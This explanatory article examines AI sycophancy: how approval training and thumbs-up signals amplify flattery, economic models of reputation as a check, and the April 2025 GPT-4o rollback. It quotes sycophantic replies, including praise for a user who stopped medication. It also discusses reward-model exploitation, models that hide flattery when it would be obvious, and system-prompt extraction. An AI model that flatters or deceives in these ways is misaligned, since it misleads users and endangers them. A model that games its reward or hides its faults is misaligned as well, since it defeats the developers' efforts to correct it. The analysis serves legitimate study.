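# Public backlash as a delayed check on sycophantic AI models: the 2025 GPT-4o rollback and its aftermath

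## How approval training produces flattery, and how complaints reach the developer

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts or their interests warrant. It comes partly from a training method that rewards the answers people like. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, which it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable". Users had complained within days of the release. Whether such complaints reliably correct the problem depends on how the flattery arises and how complaints reach the developer.

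### Three forms of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "sycophant" to ancient Athens, where it came to mean a person who used false accusations for personal advantage. The modern dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people by someone who wants something from them. The research definition concerns only what a language model writes, so a model can fit it without having such a motive.

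The simplest form of sycophancy is factual agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe a chatbot that correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbot apologised and named India. A second form is praise. A reply may open with "You are fantastic", an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), whether or not the answer that follows is right. A third form is validation of feelings or plans. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, describe a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency and dismisses a first warning. The sycophantic reply drops the warning, congratulates the user on having done the homework, and suggests lenders.

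*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, meaning whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, meaning how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. A model can show one without the other, so a developer could remove the excessive praise and leave the false agreement.

Agreement is also often correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count it as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism. But Batzner and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured whether people perceive the behaviour being studied as sycophantic. This gap matters for any check that relies on complaints, because a user who mistakes false agreement for a correct answer has no reason to complain.

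### From ratings to habit

Approval training means adjusting a model to produce responses that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. It comes late in building a chatbot, after the developer has trained the model to predict text in a very large collection of writing and then to imitate good sample answers. Raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a separate program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of response raters tend to pick. The chatbot then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer uses the scores as a reward signal to update the chatbot, making responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

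Commercial developers combine several reward signals. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and explains that their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

Raters can introduce flattery into this procedure even though no step calls for it. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of raters' choices recorded by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. A single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by at most about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one,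 and truthfulness also counted in a response's favour.

A lean that small can still produce a strong habit, because training does not copy the raters' proportions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. In the usual model of ratings, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their rewards, r:

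P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training then reweights what the model would have written anyway:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(β × r)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", and β stands for how hard the developer optimises. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time, and that the model initially gives each kind half the time. The reward gap is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 55% of the time, the same rate at which the raters choose agreement. If the raters' preferences stay the same but β rises to 5, the model agrees 73% of the time, and with β at 10 it agrees 88% of the time.

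Whether approval training increases or reduces flattery depends on whether raters tend to favour agreement or correction. Shapira and colleagues tested which of the two reward models favour, using factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept only the top scorer. As they drew more responses, the top scorers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. A reward signal that favours the truth on most prompts can therefore still train a model to flatter users on a large minority of them.

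This helps explain why, in the 2023 work, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell when Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute too.

The most recent study further narrows the claim about raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used an automated grader to score each response in 41,783 rated conversations from three datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters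 in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

There were exceptions. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader marked invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less validating one. Whether raters reward flattery therefore depends on who they are, which conversations they see and what instructions they receive. Even when raters reward agreement for good reasons, because most of the claims are valid, a model trained on their ratings may learn that agreeing scores well in general. This is a conjecture, as the team trained no model on these ratings.

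Developers now often replace human raters with a language model that grades responses against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write rubrics for 20 attractive-sounding values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained one copy of a small open model on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. After 10 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher in the models trained on the attractive-sounding values than in those trained on the opposites. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave results in both directions. The experiment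 is therefore good evidence that training can amplify a bias in the scoring, but only weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial models.

Sycophancy can also arise after training. Across 14 finished models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average. Retraining on better ratings might not remove that effect.

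### Signals from users, and the means of changing a product

Developers collect feedback from users as well as from paid raters. A user feedback signal is a reward signal or product metric taken from users' behaviour, such as thumbs-up clicks, heart reactions or return visits. These signals may be more biased than paid ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts, as users do when they click thumbs-up, reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they tend to favour the answer that shares their mistake.

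*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies from its Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, which only about 0.1% of messages did. Meta gave this signal a small weight in training one version of the chatbot and a larger weight in another. With real users, the first version received 9.7% more hearts and the second 28% more, while their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The tone became more positive and bubbly. The second version also began to say goodbye unnecessarily, because farewells had often earned hearts.

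The comparison with real users was an A/B test, in which a developer gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their ratings and usage. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests its social chatbots this way, randomly assigning users to each version, typically with 10% of traffic per version, and measuring for a week. The team decided against training directly on thumbs-up predictions because users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and a model trained on those clicks would learn to flatter. A/B tests have the same weakness if they count the same clicks, since a developer who both trains and evaluates a model on thumbs-up data has no independent measure of whether its answers improved.

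Users mostly interact with the default model, the one they get unless they choose another. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a fault in the default model reached a very large number of people at once, and a repair would too. Retraining is the most thorough repair but usually the slowest. The quickest is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can change without retraining. A rollback, which replaces a released model with an earlier version, falls between the two. OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours.

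### The reputational loop

The reputational loop is the process in which people notice a model's behaviour and complain, press coverage amplifies their complaints, and the developer decides to change the model and does so. If any step fails, the loop doesn't correct the model.

Users have to recognise sycophancy in their private conversations before they can complain about it. *Sycophantic Praise* cites a 2026 finding that experts were most consistent in calling unwarranted praise sycophantic, but disagreed about many other behaviours. If ordinary users resemble the experts, their complaints will alert the developer to unwarranted praise sooner than to wrong answers that happen to suit the user.

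Users who notice sycophancy do not always complain. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines what users write about ChatGPT, describes people who stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. At most, the developer sees a dip in usage. Some users in the same discussions blamed a business decision to keep people engaged, others blamed the training process, and others blamed users themselves. Only the first two explanations give users a reason to complain to the company. Some do complain bluntly, as in a post on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, which objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and to the lack of accountability.

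A single post is easy to overlook, but other users can amplify a complaint by repeating it, and reporters can amplify it by covering it. After the GPT-4o rollback, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story. People inside the company must then decide whether the complaints outweigh the reasons to keep the model as it is, including good ratings and usage figures. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up" in its first statement on the rollback, which shows that the complaints had reached the company but not how much they influenced its decision. Staff edit a system prompt, restore an old version or retrain the model only after a decision has been made.

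A thumbs-down click that goes into a reward signal changes the model through a standing procedure, along with millions of other clicks, and nobody has to read it. A complaint in a forum post or newspaper article can change the model only by prompting the company to act, and the company may respond in some other way, such as issuing a statement or adding a settings menu. If it restores an older model but keeps the reward signal that caused the trouble, the next round of training will push in the same direction as before.

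### Five measures of the loop

Five measures describe how well the loop works. *Delay* is the time from the start of a behaviour to its correction, split into time to notice and time to act. OpenAI began releasing its update on a Thursday, judged it faulty by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night, so most of the delay before the first repair was time to notice. *Coverage* is the share of sycophantic behaviour that triggers any complaint or correction. If users objected to flattering replies as rarely as Meta AI's users gave hearts, coverage would be about one reply in a thousand.

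*Depth* is how much a correction reduces sycophancy from a stated baseline. Returning to the previous GPT-4o could remove the sycophancy that the update had added, but not what the previous version already had. *Persistence* is whether a correction survives later releases and commercial pressure. When emoji use rose sharply in the eleventh and twelfth versions of Meta's social chatbot, Nie and colleagues changed the training data and brought it down over the next three versions. That correction would count as persistent if it held in the versions after those. *Direction* is whether the pressure on the developer is for less sycophancy or for more. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the update, which was a reason to release it, but the complaints after the release were a reason to withdraw it.

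## What theory predicts about reputation as a check

### Leaving and complaining

Users who dislike a chatbot's flattery can complain, as many did in April 2025, or they can stop using it. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, calls complaining "voice" and leaving "exit", terms he introduced in a 1970 book of the same title about how organisations such as firms recover from decline. Leaving is usually easy for a customer, while complaining takes time and effort. A successful complaint also benefits people who kept quiet, so each user has a reason to leave the complaining to someone else. On this reasoning, most dissatisfied users would leave without complaining.

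Users who leave without complaining tell the company very little. A fall in usage could reflect flattery, the price or a rival's new feature, whereas a user who complains can quote the offending reply. Departures may not even reduce a company's total usage. Hirschman points out that if every supplier has the same fault, dissatisfied customers move back and forth between them, and each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. If the leading chatbots all flatter, their developers could see steady usage while many people were looking for something better.

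Voice is more likely when a fault seems to threaten other people. In Hirschman's examples, customers switch brands when they dislike a food's taste or find a car ugly, but they speak out when the food is a health hazard or the car is unsafe. By analogy, a user who finds a chatbot's compliments tiresome may just close the window, but may protest publicly after reading that the chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking medication. Hirschman adds that people's willingness to take part in public causes rises and falls much more sharply than consumer tastes do. Complaints may therefore come in bursts that have little to do with how sycophantic models are at the time.

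The 1970 book assumed that customers lose almost nothing by leaving unless they feel some loyalty. The later essay corrects this with the example of a manufacturer that has spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialised part. Changing supplier would waste that investment, so the manufacturer does better to complain first. Regular chatbot users are in a similar position once they have learned which instructions work and built up a history of conversations. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) argues that another model is a real alternative only if people can carry their ways of working over to it. What users would lose by switching discourages them from leaving and gives those who notice a fault more reason to complain. But it also weakens the threat behind their complaints, because the company knows that few of them will leave.

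Attachment to a particular model has a similar effect on exit, and it can change what users ask for. In the keep4o movement, for example, attached users chose voice and campaigned to keep GPT-4o available. If people are attached to a model because of its warmth, their complaints will push the developer towards more sycophancy.

### What users can judge

Exit and voice both depend on customers noticing that quality is poor, and economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace the classification to Phillip Nelson in 1970. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot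 judge even afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give car repairs, taxi rides and medical treatment as examples. The owner of a repaired car can tell that it runs again, but not whether it needed the new part on the bill.

Crude praise is mostly an experience quality. Someone who asks a routine question and is told it is brilliant can see at once that the praise is excessive. Other people can see this from a screenshot, without using the chatbot. Regular users also have many chances to notice the fault, because they encounter it many times a week.

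Subtle validation is closer to a credence quality. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job and start a business, and the chatbot endorses the plan without mentioning its main weakness. The reply reads like good advice. If the business fails two years later, the failure could have many causes, and the user never sees what a more candid adviser would have said. If it succeeds, the user never notices the omission. False agreement about facts falls between crude praise and subtle validation. A user could look up which country grows the most rice, but one who is already sure of the answer has little reason to.

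Reputation can still work when buyers judge quality imperfectly. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models a market in which better firms have fewer dissatisfied customers, so they lose fewer customers and gain more by word of mouth. This holds only if the worse product leaves more people dissatisfied. Chatbots that validate users can reverse the relation, since a warning may annoy the user who needed it, while undeserved praise may lead another user to recommend the chatbot to friends. Reputation would then reward the developer whose model flatters most. How often this happens depends on how much users want flattery, which experiments can measure.

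Chatbots also differ from the standard examples of credence goods. A dishonest mechanic knows what the car needs and exploits the owner's ignorance, but a developer often does not know which of a chatbot's millions of replies were too agreeable. Hirschman's example of day care for small children is closer, because neither parents nor providers have clear standards of quality. He argues that voice (customers' complaints) is especially valuable in such cases because the provider still has to learn what good service is, and complaints are much more detailed than departures. Developers can learn from complaints about sycophancy too, but mainly about the faults that users can see.

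A developer that responds only to complaints may therefore remove the crude praise and leave the false agreement. That could make the remaining sycophancy harder to notice, because exaggerated compliments are one clue that leads people to distrust a reply.

### Lost future business as a deterrent

Complaints can correct a fault after release, and the prospect of them might also prevent it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain how the fear of losing customers can keep quality high without help from courts or regulators. In their model, a firm can sell a poor product at the price of a good one only once, because by the next period every buyer knows and nobody trusts the firm's claims of high quality again. The firm keeps its promises if the profits it expects from future sales are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

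Customers therefore have to pay somewhat more than the product costs to make. If competition has driven the price down to cost, the firm has no future profits to lose, so it will cheat. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". Spending on a brand serves as collateral, because the brand loses its value when customers leave. A growing firm needs a smaller premium, since it has more future sales at stake. On this account, a chatbot developer that expects to gain many more users has a stronger reason to protect its reputation than its current profits suggest.

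Buyers must also know which firm sold them the poor product. If they don't, the whole industry loses sales, and no single firm has much reason to improve. Complaints that "AI" flatters people would put less pressure on OpenAI than complaints about ChatGPT.

Sycophancy fits badly with the assumption that every buyer knows by the next period. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that firms gain more from cheating when customers communicate imperfectly or forget, or when new and uninformed ones keep arriving. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how much this matters. When buyers discover quality after one period, the price that just removes the temptation to cheat is:

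price = c(high) + r × (c(high) − c(low))

Here c(high) is the cost of providing the promised quality, c(low) is the cost of the lowest quality, and r is the interest rate per period. Suppose a service costs $10 a month to provide well and $6 to provide badly, and the interest rate is 1% a month. If customers discover poor quality after one month, a premium of 4 cents is enough. If discovery takes 12 months, the premium must be about 51 cents, because the firm can save $4 a month for a year before anyone reacts.

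Faults that are hard to detect have a similar effect. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of seeing the true quality in any month, the 4-cent premium becomes 40 cents. In Shapiro's equations, reputation weakens in the same way when customers are forgiving and slow to revise their opinion of a firm.

Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality with a lag. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) described sellers' temptation to take short-run gains "before buyers catch on".

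Khan (2026), an economist, is more optimistic, arguing in *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy* that flattery erodes the trust an information provider depends on and that markets are already responding. Khan says that users in finance, medicine and science are developing less sycophantic systems at premium prices, and that a growing number of firms audit and certify AI services, but gives no figures for either trend. If Khan is right, the premium prices are what Klein and Leffler would expect, and auditors could reveal faults that users cannot detect themselves. But Khan also expects casual users to keep the sycophantic versions, so this market response could leave the default model unchanged.

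### A deterrence condition with delay

In these economic models, a firm cuts quality to save money. A chatbot developer instead gains from flattery through better ratings and heavier use, even if nobody there intends to deceive anyone. The reasoning still applies to the company's decisions, such as whether to postpone a release or how much weight to give thumbs-up clicks.

Suppose that flattery earns the developer an amount g each month until month T, when the public reacts. With probability p, the developer then loses L, which covers departing customers and damage to the brand. Let d be the monthly discount factor, meaning the value today of one dollar due in a month. The threat of a backlash deters flattery if:

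p × d^T × L > g × (1 − d^T) / (1 − d)

The left side is the expected loss, discounted because it is T months away. The right side is the sum of the monthly gains until then, also discounted.

With g = 1, L = 10, p = 0.9 and d = 0.99, a backlash is 90% likely and causes a loss ten times the monthly gain. If it comes at T = 0.1, or after about three days, the expected loss is about 9.0 and the gain only 0.1. If it comes at T = 11, the expected loss is about 8.1 and the gain about 10.5. Flattery becomes worthwhile when the backlash takes longer than about 8.6 months. Without discounting, that threshold would be 9 months, so delay weakens deterrence here mainly because the gains have longer to accumulate.

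The probability of a backlash, p, matters just as much. If p falls to 0.5, the threat deters flattery only when the reaction comes within about 4.9 months. If p is 0.1, the reaction must come within about one month. Low coverage would tend to lower p. A fault that users rarely recognise is therefore hard to deter, even if the few who recognise it react quickly.

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on any company. The condition also assumes that the monthly gain is constant, the loss arrives all at once, and neither p nor L depends on T. In practice, a fault that lasts longer may harm more people and provoke a bigger reaction, which would strengthen deterrence, or people may get used to the tone and stop complaining. If flattery drives away more users than it attracts, g is negative and the developer needs no outside threat to avoid it.

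The condition also requires the developer to foresee the consequences. A company that doesn't know its update is sycophantic will release it regardless of the penalty, although the prospect of a penalty may lead it to test more carefully.

Once the backlash has begun, the company keeps the gains it has already made, so it only has to compare the further gains from leaving the model in place with the further losses. It may then withdraw a model that it had been willing to risk releasing. A quick withdrawal helps current users, but together with an apology it might also reduce L, which would leave the company with less to lose from the next risky release.

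### Why late corrections can go too far

Delay can also distort the size of a correction. Let x(t) be the excess warmth of release t, where zero is the level that serves users best and a negative value means that the model is too cold. Suppose that complaints take one release to reach the developer, so that each change responds to the release before the current one:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t−1)

Here k is the strength of the response. With k = 0.5 and two starting values of 1, the next values of x are 0.5, 0 and −0.25. The second correction brings the model to the right level, zero. But the developer is still acting on complaints about the release that was 0.5 too warm, so it reduces warmth again and makes the model too cold. The model stays at −0.25 for one more release, then warms to slightly above zero and settles through ever smaller swings.

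Without the delay, the same strength of response would halve the excess from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the model would never become too cold. The developer can avoid overshooting despite the delay by responding more gently, with k no higher than 0.25. If k is between 0.25 and 1, the swings die out, and if it is above 1, they grow. Strong public pressure for an immediate fix could therefore make the swings worse if the company's information is out of date.

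Like the deterrence condition, this is an illustration and is not fitted to data. It reduces warmth to one number and weighs complaints about coldness and flattery equally. Real users disagree about how warm a chatbot should be, so no single level suits them all. A developer can also break the pattern by measuring each new version before release, or by allowing for the correction it has already made.

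### Predictions

The theory predicts that reputation works best as a check on sudden, visible faults. When an update makes a chatbot start praising people extravagantly overnight, users can compare it with the previous day's version, and many will notice at the same time. Complaints should appear within days and a correction soon after. A widely noticed fault that stayed in the default model for months would count against this prediction. If the developer had decided to withdraw the update before the complaints began, the speed of the correction would not show whether reputation works as a check.

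Reputation should be a weak check on sycophancy that grows gradually or that users welcome. Gradual change gives users no clear point of comparison, and people who like a reply seldom look for its faults. Audits should find that crude praise falls after a backlash, while validation of doubtful plans and agreement with mistaken beliefs fall less or not at all. If all three fall together, developers are probably responding to something besides the faults that users can see, such as their own tests or the threat of lawsuits.

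Models could swing between too much warmth and too little, depending on how strongly developers react and how old their information is. Good evidence of overcorrection would be measurements of successive models in which criticism becomes excessive, or support drops below what users need, before the developer restores some of the warmth. Complaints that a new model is cold would not be enough, because people who liked the earlier flattery would object even to a well-judged correction.

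## Case report: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had the kind of fault that reputational pressure should correct best, because it appeared suddenly and people could recognise it from a screenshot. The case is also unusually well documented. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In November, the *New York Times* published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others on condition of anonymity.

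### The training change

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had updated it several times by April 2025 without changing its name. OpenAI explained on 2 May that, for each update, staff develop many small adjustments to the later stages of training, test them separately, and combine them into a single model that they evaluate for release. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

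One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not disclose what the primary signal measured, how much influence it lost or how much each change contributed.

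Separate tests can miss such a problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. The candid reply still leads by 0.4 points with one new signal, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 with both. If the model starts by giving each kind of reply half the time, the reweighting formula from the first section, with β at 5, produces flattery in 0.7% of replies under the primary signal alone, 12% with one new signal and 73% with both. A developer that measured sycophancy would notice the rise to 12% when testing either new signal alone, but one that measured only coding, mathematics and user satisfaction might see two separate improvements and combine them.

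The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) guessed as an outsider that OpenAI had probably trained a reward model to predict the clicks, and that the chatbot had then learned to exploit it because reinforcement learning with several rewards optimizes whichever is easiest to raise. Such a reward model would also learn from weaker evidence than usual, because raters normally compare two replies, while a click records a reaction to only one. A user who approves of a flattering answer may never have seen a candid alternative.

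It is unclear how new this use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. OpenAI's 29 April post described such feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but its 2 May post presented the reward signal based on it as an addition. This surprised Willison (2025), because the company had been collecting the feedback for a couple of years.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that researchers also trained GPT-4o updates on ChatGPT users' choices within millions of pairs of slightly different answers. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a *Journal* passage that gives the method's internal name, "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If OpenAI also used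 this method for the versions before April, withdrawing the update removed the thumbs signal but left other training on user approval in place.

The role of memory is even less certain. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, expected a stronger effect because a model that remembers a user can better predict what that user wants to hear. The effect of user profiles on other models gives this some support.

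### The release decision

Engineers created many versions of the April update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, and a version that staff came to call HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its A/B metrics, but the only reason it gives for the launch is that users who tried the model liked it.

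The test was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI used the same kind of clicks to train the model and to compare versions. Return visits were a more independent measure, but they could not show whether people came back for good help or for compliments.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to the model and judged how it behaved. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, said that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly" off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts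 could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy informally but did not name it in its test results.

The testers' doubts could not formally block the launch. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for some other faults, such as deception, but mainly to track its overall progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though sycophancy violated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

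OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the impressions of a few colleagues. It relied on the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call". Lambert was sympathetic, estimating that the company had checked perhaps hundreds of signals. He added that models often seem slightly strange to their testers, so relying on such impressions feels risky. But hundreds of good results offered little reassurance if none of them measured what the testers had sensed. Mowshowitz would have let the testers veto the launch until someone explained what was wrong and persuaded them to lift the veto.

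OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not foresee how users would react, so fear of a backlash could do little to prevent this release.

### From rollout to rollback

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's 2 May post. The details of Tuesday's rollback come from Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) and a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

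| Date in 2025 | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout, and Altman announces that the update has improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complain at once. |
| Saturday 26 April | OpenAI monitors usage and feedback. |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and changes the system prompt late that night. |
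| Monday 28 April | Staff gather in an improvised war room, and OpenAI begins the rollback. |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI finishes the rollback for free users, then for paying users, and publishes its first explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation. |

Many of the complaints came with screenshots. One Reddit user had proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" in the reply that Willison (2025) reproduced, and according to the user it also recommended investing $30,000. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that when a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,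 describes a user who claimed to have saved a toaster by diverting a runaway trolley towards three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most".

At least some of these prompts were tests. The trolley story was invented, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe another user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The model replied that it "has potential". Such examples are good evidence of how far the model would go when provoked, but not of how often it flattered people in ordinary conversations. Unlike the praise for silly businesses, the medication reply validated a dangerous decision.

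OpenAI first changed the system prompt. The company had not published the prompt, but a user known as Pliny the Liberator had got the chatbot to reveal it before and after the change, and Willison (2025) compared the two versions. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

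The change to the system prompt caused some confusion about why the model had become sycophantic. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and Willison at first thought the line about matching the user's vibe was responsible. OpenAI later confirmed that this line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt since long before the update. The new wording was a temporary fix until the rollback.

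A new prompt could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for a later model, that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than further training does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". That would remove the evidence on which complaints depend.

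### How long the correction took

OpenAI did not publish exact times, so the delay can only be estimated in days. The company took about three days to notice the problem, from the start of the rollout on Thursday to Sunday. How long it then took to act depends on which repair counts as the correction. It changed the system prompt within hours, began the rollback after about a day, and had restored the earlier version for all users after about two days. The whole episode, from the first affected conversations to the end of the rollback, took about five days. Lambert puts it at about 3.5 days and Georgetown Law at four, apparently because both start counting on 25 April.

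These figures use the date when the company as a whole accepted that something was wrong. The order of events in the *Times* account implies that Model Behavior was already discussing sycophancy before the launch. If so, some staff had noticed the problem by then, and nearly all of the delay came between noticing it and acting on it. The complaints would then have mattered because they made the company take seriously what its own testers had sensed.

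Five days is fast for a correction, but the rollback changed only future replies. It did not help users who had already acted on bad advice or still believed it. In July, Georgetown Law was still asking how OpenAI had told users that the replies they received might have validated their doubts or encouraged impulsive actions.

### Did the complaints cause the withdrawal?

The order of events fits the reputational loop. Users complained from the first day, and the company reversed its decision over the weekend. OpenAI says it spent those two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but does not say how much each influenced the decision. Its 2 May post also does not distinguish public criticism from feedback that users gave inside the product.

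The best reason to think that the complaints mattered is that users in OpenAI's earlier A/B test had preferred HH and returned more often. If the figures still looked like that after the full release, they supported keeping the model, and the main new information was that many users strongly disliked it. But OpenAI has not published its usage data for that weekend, and people who saw daily praise in all their conversations may have started to click thumbs-down. Alternatively, staff who had doubted HH before the launch may have won the argument once they had more examples.

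OpenAI could also act quickly without a public outcry. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after releasing it because, according to its *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The speed of the GPT-4o withdrawal therefore does not prove that concern for its reputation was the cause. But OpenAI's monitoring could detect the o4-mini fault, whereas the company had no launch test for sycophancy in April. Users probably supplied information that it was not collecting in any other way.

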